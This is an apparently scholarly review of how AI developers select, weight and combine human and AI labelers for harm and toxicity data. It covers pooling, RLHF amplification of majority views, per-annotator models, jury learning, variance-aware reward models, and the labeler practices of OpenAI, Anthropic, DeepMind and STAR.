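The reward gap changes sign only when more than a third of the labelers share the experience. If only one labeler in ten has it, greater certainty from that person would hardly change the gap, which would still be 0.53 even if they never chose A.

The example shows that pooling dilutes the tenth labeler's judgment, but not that this judgment is right. The arithmetic would be the same if A were a harmless song lyric and the tenth labeler had a low threshold for seeing threats. In that case, pooling would protect the model from a false alarm.

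A majority vote removes even more of the dissent. If the developer first takes a vote among the ten and drops ties, A wins about 89% of the time and the gap grows to 2.1.

Later training can have a similar effect. In RLHF, the developer trains the language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty of strength β for straying from its original behavior. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the model's original odds of giving A rather than B by e<sup>gap/β</sup>. With even original odds and a β of 0.1, the model ends up giving A more than 300 times as often as B, even though labelers chose B more than a third of the time. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this concentration on a few favored outputs "preference collapse" and notes that it further amplifies majority views.

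The one-third in this example is a share of the labels on a comparison, not necessarily of the people hired. A developer whose labelers are one-tenth former extremists could still have them supply half the labels on coded propaganda, which would make the gap in the example −0.41.

### What a choice between two outputs leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity. They prove that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An output's Borda count here is the average chance that people prefer it to each alternative.

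In a hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its users' preferences. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms low-income applicants.

The same can happen with harm labels. Suppose nine people each value output A one point more than output B, but A leaves a tenth person 20 points worse off than B. On average A is worse by 1.1 points, yet it wins nine comparisons in ten. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such averages from choices alone, however many choices people make. A developer would have to ask how bad each output is. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences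 could be dangerous, and Borda count already gives people a reason to exaggerate. For example, the tenth person could lower A's reward by ranking it below outputs they actually consider worse.

### Modeling each labeler separately

One remedy is to predict each labeler's judgments separately before combining them. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a hate speech classifier with a separate prediction head, a small final layer, for each labeler. The heads share the layers that process the text, so each one learns one person's habits while benefiting from everybody's labels.

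They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labeled by 18 annotators, with about three labels per post. A majority vote of the heads' predictions had an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training a separate model for each annotator scored only 53.5, because some annotators had labeled too few posts. The model with heads took about 22 minutes to train, barely longer than the model trained on majority labels.

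This is a modest gain, and Davani and colleagues measured it against the annotators' majority label, so it can't show that the model preserved a correct minority view. A developer can also read the output of the tenth labeler's head separately, which is the more relevant advantage. But that head needs examples to learn from. In a second dataset, about emotions, some annotators had never used a particular label in the training data, so their heads had no examples of it. The head of a labeler who recognizes a rare kind of threat could easily have the same problem.

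#### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the developer decide whose predicted judgments count. Like a film recommender, their model predicts each annotator's rating of a new comment from that person's earlier ratings, the groups they belong to and the ratings of similar people. The developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages.

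"Jury Learning" used Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, which run from 0 to 4. The jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for every annotator of a comment. The standard classifier did worst for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the jury model.

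When 16 moderators of online communities designed juries, their choices changed 13.6% of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Annotators had disagreed in 46.4% of pairs of ratings for the comments whose labels changed, compared with 37.2% for the rest. This shows that a jury's composition affects its decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

The moderators filled seats by gender, race and politics. Seven said they gave a group more or less voice depending on its relevant experience or knowledge, so they were using identity as a proxy for these. Kumar and colleagues had also asked people whether they had been targets of abuse, and a developer could fill seats by that answer instead. One such juror among 12 would still have little effect on the jury's average. Since most annotators rated only about 20 comments, the model would often be predicting a juror's reading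 of a coded phrase from other people's readings of it.

#### Predicting what the targeted group would say

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a system that removes the need to choose a jury. One part predicts which group a comment targets, and another predicts how annotators from that group would rate it. The system's error in predicting their average rating was 0.59 points, down from 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. Predicting the targeted group is a weak point. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the system named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time.

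Fleisig and colleagues accept that only some disagreement arises because the dissenters are better informed. They still argue that members of a targeted group are well placed to judge harm, because they would suffer it and probably have the most relevant experience. The first reason concerns whose judgment should count. The second concerns accuracy, which the study can't test because it scores the system by how well it matches the group's own ratings.

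Unusually, their model also used people's answers about whether they had been targeted. They don't report how much that answer alone helped. The most useful single answer was whether someone thought toxic posts were a problem, which fits Sap and colleagues' finding that beliefs matter more than race.

### Why earlier labels predict better than demographics

Gordon et al. and Fleisig et al. used the same ratings but seem to disagree about what information about a labeler a model needs.

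| What the model knew about the rater | Average error, Gordon and colleagues | Average error, Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | Not tested | 0.69 |
| Demographics and an ID number | 0.61 | 0.85 |

An ID number doesn't describe a person, but it lets the model connect a new prediction with that person's earlier labels. Including the ID helped a great deal in one study and slightly hurt in the other. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their model may have made poor use of bare numbers because it was built for text.

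Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, examined the question by training a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how each person would label a text. They used five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Each version of the model received either the text alone or the text plus the person's ID number, their demographics (age, gender, race and education), or both.

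For people whose other labels the model had seen, demographics improved its predictions a little and the labeler's ID number improved them far more. Adding demographics to the ID number brought no substantial gain. For people whose labels it had never seen, demographics barely improved on the text alone. If the model had learned how older women label, for example, it should have been able to use that to predict the labels of an older woman whose labels it hadn't seen.

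The small gain from demographics came mostly from people with unusual profiles. In the intimacy dataset, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man in his late forties who hadn't gone to college, so his profile was enough to identify him.

This may also explain Fleisig and colleagues' results. More than 91% of the distinct sets of answers in their data each belonged to only one annotator, so their model could have recognized individuals by their answers. Their test used new comments but not necessarily new people, so it can't rule this out.

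So a developer learns very little about how someone will label from their race or gender, and would learn much more from a trial batch. Yin, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) similarly built their hate speech detector, *AnnoBERT*, on annotators' labeling histories because demographic data are often missing or imprecise. But a trial batch measures accuracy only if it has an answer key, as a set of loan offers known to be real or fake would. Without one, a developer who picks people by their trial labels is simply choosing which labels the data will contain.

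Orlikowski and colleagues tested only four traits, none of which was direct experience, and only annotators in the United States. An experience such as being stalked also wouldn't help anyone judge whether an email is polite. Identity seems to matter most when the content concerns the annotator's own group, and few of these texts did. Groups can also differ in their average ratings even if membership does little to predict any one person's ratings, and that average difference would still affect a reward model.

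### Reward models that keep the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is a reward model that gives each output a range of scores. In one version, output A has an average score μ<sub>A</sub> and a spread σ<sub>A</sub>, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)),

where Φ gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a value. If labelers sharply disagree about A, its range should be wide, and the developer can choose to train on the bottom of the range.

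The researchers tried this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some workers had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the jailbreaks. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of possible scores cut this to 20% or 13%, depending on the version, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by about two percentage points.

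In the example with ten labelers, the bottom of the range could preserve the tenth labeler's judgment that an output is harmful, whether or not that judgment is correct. The method therefore lowers the reward model's threshold for treating an output as harmful without establishing who was right. The disagreement in this experiment was between two sets of instructions, each covering about half of the data, and one dissenter in ten would be harder to detect.

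Choices between pairs also don't determine both the averages and the spreads, because the formula above predicts the same choices if all of them are doubled. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes solving this by adding rough labels such as "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual outputs. Where a dataset lacks these labels, the researchers get them from other reward models or from a language model, which may miss the same coded threats that most people miss.

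Other recent methods model individual people or groups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes each annotator's reward as a weighted average of a few components that all annotators share, then forms a jury from the results. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree, and reports better results than either majority voting or one model per annotator. Both methods need less data because they share information across annotators, but this could obscure one person's rare knowledge. A former extremist who labels like everyone else except on one movement's slang would probably be grouped with people who don't know that slang. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that a method can take in diverse judgments and still lose them if it selects a single target at the end.

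In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how the handling of disagreement between raters affects the language model itself. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, with about three people per reply, and trained models on the ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 points with training on every rating, 0.229 with the average rating and 0.158 with the majority vote. Averaging leaves one rating per reply, as majority voting does, so most of the benefit probably came from counting the minority's ratings rather than from having more data.

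Models trained on women's ratings were also 3.4 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. The women had rated the same replies as more toxic than the men had, so this could reflect a lower threshold for calling a reply toxic. Differences between labelers can therefore affect the finished model, whether or not either group is more accurate.

### Sending contested items to experts

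A developer who can't afford experienced labelers for every item could reserve them for disputed ones. Davani et al. and Fleisig et al. both suggest using predicted disagreement to choose which items go to human moderators. In Davani et al.'s model, the variance of the heads' predictions could range from 0, when all agreed, to 0.25, when they split evenly. It averaged 0.049 when the model matched the annotators' majority label and 0.170 when it didn't. Neither team tested whether experienced labelers labeled the selected items better.

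Disagreement is an imperfect sign that an expert is needed. Any three of the nine ordinary labelers in the example will disagree about a pair 63% of the time, just because each is a little unsure. Replacing one of them with the experienced labeler raises this to 87%. The developer would therefore send experts many pairs that require no special knowledge. And if one person in ten has the experience, three randomly chosen labelers will include such a person only 27% of the time. Waseem's plan to ask activists about the tweets that divided the crowd has the same limitation.

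Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed. If they find coded threats there, the developer can search for similar items and send the experts those too.

### Whether AI judges label like insiders or outsiders

Developers increasingly use language models to label data. On ModelCitizens, existing toxicity detectors matched the insiders' labels on 63.6% of posts on average, and on 59.6% of those with a surrounding conversation. Reliance on outsiders' labels, which Suvarna and colleagues blame, can't fully explain the mismatch, because a detector that copied the outsiders' labels perfectly would have matched the insiders' on about 72.5% of posts.

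In Phutane and colleagues' study of ableist comments, Claude and Gemini also didn't match either group's ratings. Claude's average was higher than both groups' averages, and Gemini's was lower than both.

An AI judge's threshold for calling something hateful can also depend on which group is targeted. *Rating the Raters* (2026) extends Sachdeva and colleagues' model to language models, adding a term for each combination of AI judge and targeted group. Of these 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant, compared with about six expected by chance. For some groups, every AI judge was more likely to rate content as hateful than its other ratings would suggest. A developer therefore can't correct an AI judge by making it equally stricter or more lenient for all groups.

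*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) is more reassuring. Across four datasets and three language models, the models' agreement with human annotators depended mainly on how much people disagreed about an item, not on the annotators' demographics. The paper concludes that language models can label such data without substantially misrepresenting particular groups. This may be true for broad groups but not for people with direct experience, because knowledge that few people have affects few labels and would hardly show up in an average by race or gender.

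A direct test would collect labels from people with and without the experience, score each AI judge against both sets, and separately examine the items where the two groups disagree. Where an answer key exists, researchers could also check which labels are right. Developers would need to do this before handing the labeling over to an AI judge. If the judge supplies every label and misses a coded threat, a separate head, a jury or a wider range of scores would have no dissenting label to preserve.

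## How AI developers choose labelers, and which choices the evidence supports

Whom a developer should hire depends on the labels' purpose, which developers rarely state. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play in RLHF: extension, evidence and authority. Each role calls for different people and different ways of checking and combining their labels.

### Three roles for annotators

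In extension, annotators label cases the designers have no time to consider. They try to answer as a designer would, and a designer who disagrees with a label can overrule it.

In the evidence role, annotators tell designers something the designers don't already know. It may be a fact, such as whether a message is a scam, or a community's opinion, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence just because they would have labeled the item differently.

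In the authority role, annotators decide a question on the public's behalf. This gives designers a reason to follow the labels because of who gave them, whether or not they think the labels are correct.

| Role | Who qualifies | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' labels or with one another | One answer per item, such as the majority's |
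| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | See how far annotators agree | Usually one answer per item |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who judge the community's views well | Use neither designers' labels nor agreement | The share of people giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Use neither designers' labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

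Direct experience mainly qualifies people to give evidence. It can teach them facts that others don't know, and it makes them members of the group whose reactions a developer may want to survey. It gives them no obvious advantage in guessing what a company's designers would say. Coyne allows for one exception, which is that designers who simply want the labels to be true should choose people who are good at finding the truth.

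Coyne's checks work badly on questions of fact when few people know the answer. Coyne defends the majority vote with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 11 annotators independently has a 70% chance of labeling an item correctly, the majority will be right 92% of the time. But if the item contains a code that most people misread, and each annotator has a 30% chance of labeling it correctly, the majority will be right 8% of the time. Any two annotators will agree 58% of the time in both cases, so an answer key can distinguish the cases but a measure of agreement can't.

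### A say that doesn't depend on accuracy

It may be fair to give people who have suffered a harm a say in how AI systems handle it, even if they label no more accurately than anyone else. They are harmed when a system fails, and they may have had little influence over it so far.

Past fraud victims in Kubilay and colleagues' study were no better than other people at spotting scams. That result doesn't weaken victims' claim to help decide how many honest messages a filter may block to stop one scam. Someone who left a neo-Nazi group last year may understand its slang better than any other available labeler but have no special claim to decide what counts as hate speech.

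Coyne argues that annotators have authority only as a group that represents the relevant population, and only if the developer has agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. Coyne also says minority groups may deserve some influence even where they are too few to earn it by numbers. A panel of stalking survivors could meet both conditions for authority if its members were typical of survivors and the developer committed in advance to follow its decisions. Hiring three survivors as labelers while keeping the right to discard their labels would fall far short.

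Combining extension with authority is inconsistent, because a developer can't treat people as independent decision-makers and also remove them for disagreeing with the designers. Coyne warns that a company that advertises its annotators' independence while keeping control may seem to have given them responsibility that it still holds. Developers who publicize their labelers' lived experience run the same risk.

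### How three companies chose labelers in 2022

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The company hired about 40 contractors and wanted people who were good at identifying potentially harmful outputs. It screened candidates in four ways:

- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
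- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of outputs
- how well they wrote replies to sensitive prompts, in the researchers' opinion
- how they answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two. They included the last question because, for legal reasons, they couldn't hire by demographic criteria. That question concerns skill rather than identity, but it measures candidates' confidence, which Kahneman and Klein found to be an unreliable sign of accuracy.

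Coyne classifies this work as extension, and the agreement tests fit that description. They suit a company that wants its own judgment applied consistently, but they would be a poor way to find people who know more than the researchers. A candidate who recognized a coded insult the researchers had missed would lose marks for it.

The screening had no visible effect on agreement. OpenAI also hired contractors who hadn't taken the test, and they agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. Both groups preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the older GPT-3's. But this is weak evidence about harm labels, because only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content, and OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training. The screened group could have been much better at recognizing harm without that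 showing in the overall figures.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers spot-checked crowdworkers' writing instead of filtering workers by label agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well. They later found that workers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

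Coyne interprets this as the evidence role, with good writing taken as a sign of good judgment. If workers are supposed to contribute something of their own, their low agreement with the researchers is not an objection. But nobody tested whether good writers recognize harm better, and there is little reason to expect them to know how a romance scam begins.

Anthropic also hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd", but when the researchers first evaluated their workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. A group that small will often include nobody with experience of a particular harm unless the developer selects for it. If one person in 20 has lived through the harm, a random group of 20 has a 36% chance of including nobody who has. If one person in 100 has, the chance is 82%.

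DeepMind divided harm into specific rules for its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." To test whether this helped, DeepMind had people judge whether the same conversations broke any specific harm rule and whether they were harmful in general. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for general harm. OpenAI had earlier stopped asking InstructGPT labelers whether outputs were "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation, and instead asked about particulars, such as whether an output denigrated a protected class.

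Specific questions also made the labels more useful for training. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a model trained to judge each rule separately would rank them correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only to judge whether a conversation broke any rule.

Coyne places Sparrow in the evidence role because annotators applying its rules have to detect something in the text. But the training looks more like the extension role, since raters practiced on five to ten tasks with answers and explanations written by the researchers, then had to pass 75% of the checks the researchers had also written. Agreement among raters was low on subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions (slight or indirect expressions of bias). Direct experience might have helped there, but the raters were all British residents with university degrees, and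 81% were white.

Asking about specific rules can also miss harms that no rule covers. When Glaese and colleagues asked people to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained one that the specific rules didn't cover. Developers therefore need some open-ended work alongside the rules. People with direct experience are plausible candidates for it, just as Flint's residents were well placed to notice that something was wrong with their water.

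*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers labeled for harm, shows how much training can increase agreement between annotators and researchers. The project employed 70 full-time crowdworkers, who at first disagreed with the researchers about matters such as how a chatbot should discuss gun control. The company managing the workers then talked with the researchers almost daily, and over two months agreement rose from 60–70% to about 90%. This is a success if labelers are meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but it might be a loss if they are meant to provide evidence, since workers who learn to answer like the researchers may also stop reporting what the researchers can't see.

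### Clinicians, matched raters and AI judges

More recently, developers have sought out people with qualifications relevant to particular harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped improve replies to users in distress by writing model answers, giving advice and rating replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in conversations about severe mental illness, suicide and emotional dependence on the chatbot. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

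The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. How much of that agreement would occur by chance depends on how many replies were undesirable. If half were, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If only one in five was, clinicians would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. The specialists disagreed about a quarter of the time, which fits Jafari and colleagues' finding that three psychiatrists had different but coherent approaches to suicidal users.

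Clinicians have seen many cases and usually learn how at least some of them turned out, so they are a sensible choice for judging whether a reply is medically safe. But their reviews measured which replies they approved of, not how users fared afterwards. They also qualified through professional training and practice, not through a crisis of their own. Someone who has been suicidal might be a better judge of whether a reply would feel cold or patronizing at such a moment. Dror thinks lived experience gives people an advantage in judging claims of this kind that others can't acquire.

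Google DeepMind's STAR method tries to match raters to the people at risk. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people try to get a language model to break a rule, a practice called red teaming. When an attack targeted a group defined by race, gender or both, members of that group judged whether the model had broken the rule. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged attacks in their own fields. The researchers also assigned some conversations to outsiders for comparison.

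Insiders said the model broke the rule against hate speech in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For the rule against stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The paper gives the outsiders' combined rate for both rules as 30% in one place and 39% in another, so the gaps for the separate rules are safer to use. Most conversations had judges from only one group, so insiders and outsiders were largely rating different material.

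Weidinger and colleagues describe the insiders' labels as more sensitive. But insiders could equally have flagged more because they had a lower threshold for flagging, and there was no answer key to show which explanation was right. The raters' written reasons are more informative. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A fixed difference in threshold wouldn't produce both patterns, so the two groups were probably looking for partly different things. Insiders may have recognized some references that outsiders missed, but they may also have had a different idea of how the model should treat its users.

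The researchers also expected insiders to be better attackers because they would know the insults and stereotypes aimed at their own group, but found no significant difference. Insiders may still have known more, since an attack's success also depends on how the model responds.

STAR justifies matching raters to the group concerned by arguing that members of a group have relevant expertise and that affected communities have a more legitimate claim to judge offense against them. Under Coyne's distinctions, these arguments need different support. The expertise claim requires evidence that matched raters judge accurately, which the study doesn't provide. The legitimacy claim would require a representative group, but only two matched raters judged each conversation. Matching has the best support when a developer wants to know how members of a group react and collects enough of their reactions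 to find out. Because matching selects raters by identity, a matched rater may never have suffered the abuse in question.

STAR's way of handling disagreement would be useful in any of the roles. When two raters differed by at least two steps on a four-point scale, a third read the conversation and both raters' reasons before giving a judgment. The third rater typically weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. An insider who recognizes coded language can therefore explain it to the third rater, whereas in an ordinary vote the other raters would not see the explanation.

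By 2026, language models had taken over much of the judging. Coyne describes this as a major new trend. A model ranks replies, often by applying written principles, and early studies found that this worked about as well as human feedback or better, at lower cost. If the designers write the principles, the method is partly extension. But the model also relies on what it learned from its training text about how people use words like "threatening", which is closer to evidence. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variation on this method, a representative outside group chooses the principles, which adds authority.

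People with direct experience, such as a fraud victim or a former gang member, can contribute a sentence to the written principles instead of labeling thousands of items. When slang changes, a developer can also revise a sentence faster than a dataset. But people can write down only what they realize they know, and the young men who worked with Frey and colleagues at first left out much of what they knew because it seemed obvious to them.

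Developers also need to check AI judges against people. OpenAI's automated evaluation rated the new GPT-5 as following the company's written guidance in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. That is a smaller improvement, but it is measured against a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other. A stricter check would have clinicians and the AI judge rate the same replies.

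### What recruiting for experience costs

#### Distress

Labeling harmful material upsets some people regardless of their history. Glaese and colleagues asked raters whether the harmful language had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without it. Raters who tried to provoke Sparrow said yes in 2.3% of 533 completed surveys, as did 13 of the 209 raters (6.2%) who read and rated conversations. In an earlier study of toxic language that the paper cites, the figure was 62.3%.

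Glaese and colleagues were surprised by the difference. They suggest that letting people skip tasks and mixing harmful topics with harmless ones may have helped, but they didn't test this. Skipping didn't protect everyone, because raters saw a conversation before deciding whether to skip it. One person pointed out that even being asked to consider a topic could be distressing.

These were ordinary raters. People who have lived through the harm may well react more strongly, as the survivors in Bockers and colleagues' experiment did to the recorded assault. Although those survivors were psychiatric inpatients, the result is a reason to offer labelers support before they ask for it. Díaz and colleagues note that crowdworkers often can't tell in advance that a job contains disturbing material, and that confidentiality agreements may prevent them from talking about it afterwards, even to get support.

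#### Disclosure

To recruit people for their experience, a developer has to ask about it. In Arzberger and colleagues' study, one woman worried about who would see what she had written about herself, though the study asked about nothing as sensitive as a history of rape. Workers are also in a weak position to refuse. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had experienced rejected work or gone unpaid. Someone who depends on such work may fear losing the job if they decline to answer a "voluntary" question.

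Paying people for having suffered harm also gives others a reason to claim falsely that they have. Asking about such experiences is already intrusive, and asking for proof would be more so. This is another argument for testing applicants on skills such as recognizing coded language, because lying about their experience wouldn't help them pass.

#### Small pools and spokespeople

Google DeepMind failed to find as many nonbinary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as STAR required. Recent defectors from one movement, or survivors of one kind of stalking, would be far harder to find than Asian or Hispanic men, who are large groups. A developer who finds only a few will have to rely on them heavily.

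A small pool also makes it tempting to treat one person's views as those of a whole group. This can be misleading, because young men who had been in gangs disagreed with each other, as did people judging slurs aimed at their own communities. It is also unfair to the person, who may have agreed to report only their own reaction and then finds it presented as what survivors think. Táíwò's warning applies as well, since the people available for such work probably had an easier time than many who aren't.

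### A selection procedure

Suppose a developer wants labels for messages that may be recruiting people into an extremist movement.

#### Decide what each label is about

The question "Is this harmful?" combines at least four questions. Whether a message uses the movement's coded language is a question of fact. Deciding whether it breaks the developer's policy means extending the policy to that message. How threatening members of the targeted group find it requires evidence about that group's views. Whether a chatbot should be willing to discuss the movement's ideas at all is a decision for someone with the authority to make it. Coyne recommends separate procedures for such questions, each with its own annotators. The experiments on the labeling task support separating them, since people in Sparrow's test agreed more when they judged specific rules.

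Former extremists are strong candidates only for interpreting coded language. Trained staff can apply the policy. To judge threat, developers need a sample of the targeted group large enough to show how much its members differ. They need a representative group of the public to decide what a chatbot should discuss.

#### Test candidates against an answer key

To answer the question about coded language, the developer can use the test of former extremists described earlier, which mixes coded messages with innocent ones that look similar. The innocent messages help distinguish knowledge from suspicion. Among the studies with an answer key, the history quiz could make this distinction because it included invented events, but the study using a recorded assault couldn't because it had no harmless version.

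A pass mark of 75% correct, like the ones at OpenAI and DeepMind, is risky here. If four-fifths of the test messages were innocent, a candidate who never flagged anything would pass. The developer should instead use d′, which measures how well a candidate distinguishes harmful messages from innocent ones.

Candidates should first learn what the task requires. *Cicero* (2018), a study of crowdworkers who debated their answers with one another, found that questions with known answers didn't work as a filter on their own, because workers didn't learn the rules of a complex task from them. The researchers combined training with testing and gave feedback after each practice question. Without such training, a former extremist might fail the test because the form is confusing.

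The developer should give the same test to ordinary annotators who have a page of notes on the movement's slang. If they do as well as former members, the developer needs former members mainly to keep the notes up to date. If people with direct experience are no more accurate than others, as in the Kenyan test of scam messages, the developer has no reason, as far as accuracy is concerned, to ask victims to read such material again.

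Repeating a few items would show whether candidates label consistently, but dropping the inconsistent ones can change the results. *Position* reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators from one dataset reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Someone can also be consistent while misunderstanding what "harmful" is supposed to mean, so repeated items are a useful addition to the answer key but can't replace it.

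#### Record experience as well as identity

Developers should ask candidates what kind of experience they have had, how much, how recently, and how often they found out whether their suspicions were right. Theories of expertise predict that these details matter. Surveys also support asking, because Kumar and colleagues found that having been a target and belonging to a targeted group were each related to people's ratings. Adding race, gender, age and education to models that predict individual labels improved the predictions very little.

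A test can't entirely replace this record, because the test covers only codes its writers already knew about. With the record, the developer can identify people who might recognize a new code, and researchers can check whether experience predicts accuracy.

If developers ask about labelers' experiences after the labeling, the ratings can influence the answers. The experiment with the AXLE procedure suggests that discussing people's lives just before they label can raise their ratings. Asking at sign-up, some days earlier, avoids most of both problems. Answers should be optional, and the people choosing labelers don't need to see names. OpenAI's researchers selected labelers for InstructGPT from anonymized data.

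#### Send experienced people the items where their knowledge matters

The small panels show that insiders and outsiders may differ sharply on one kind of item and hardly at all on another, as the Chicago annotators did on aggression and loss. Developers should therefore give former extremists messages with possible coded language, messages that divided other annotators, and a random sample of those that everyone else considered harmless. Former extremists should supply most of the labels on the coded items, so that pooling doesn't dilute their judgments. Developers shouldn't ask them to predict which users will turn violent unless they have passed a separate test of that ability.

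Annotators with direct experience should also write down what they recognized, since in several studies people without that experience could use such explanations. These notes can spare others with the same history from reading similar material. Annotators should see each text's topic before the text itself and be able to decline it without losing pay.

If an AI judge does most of the labeling, the same people can write test items for it and check a sample of its decisions. The test should include codes that aren't in the judge's written principles, because it is most likely to miss those.
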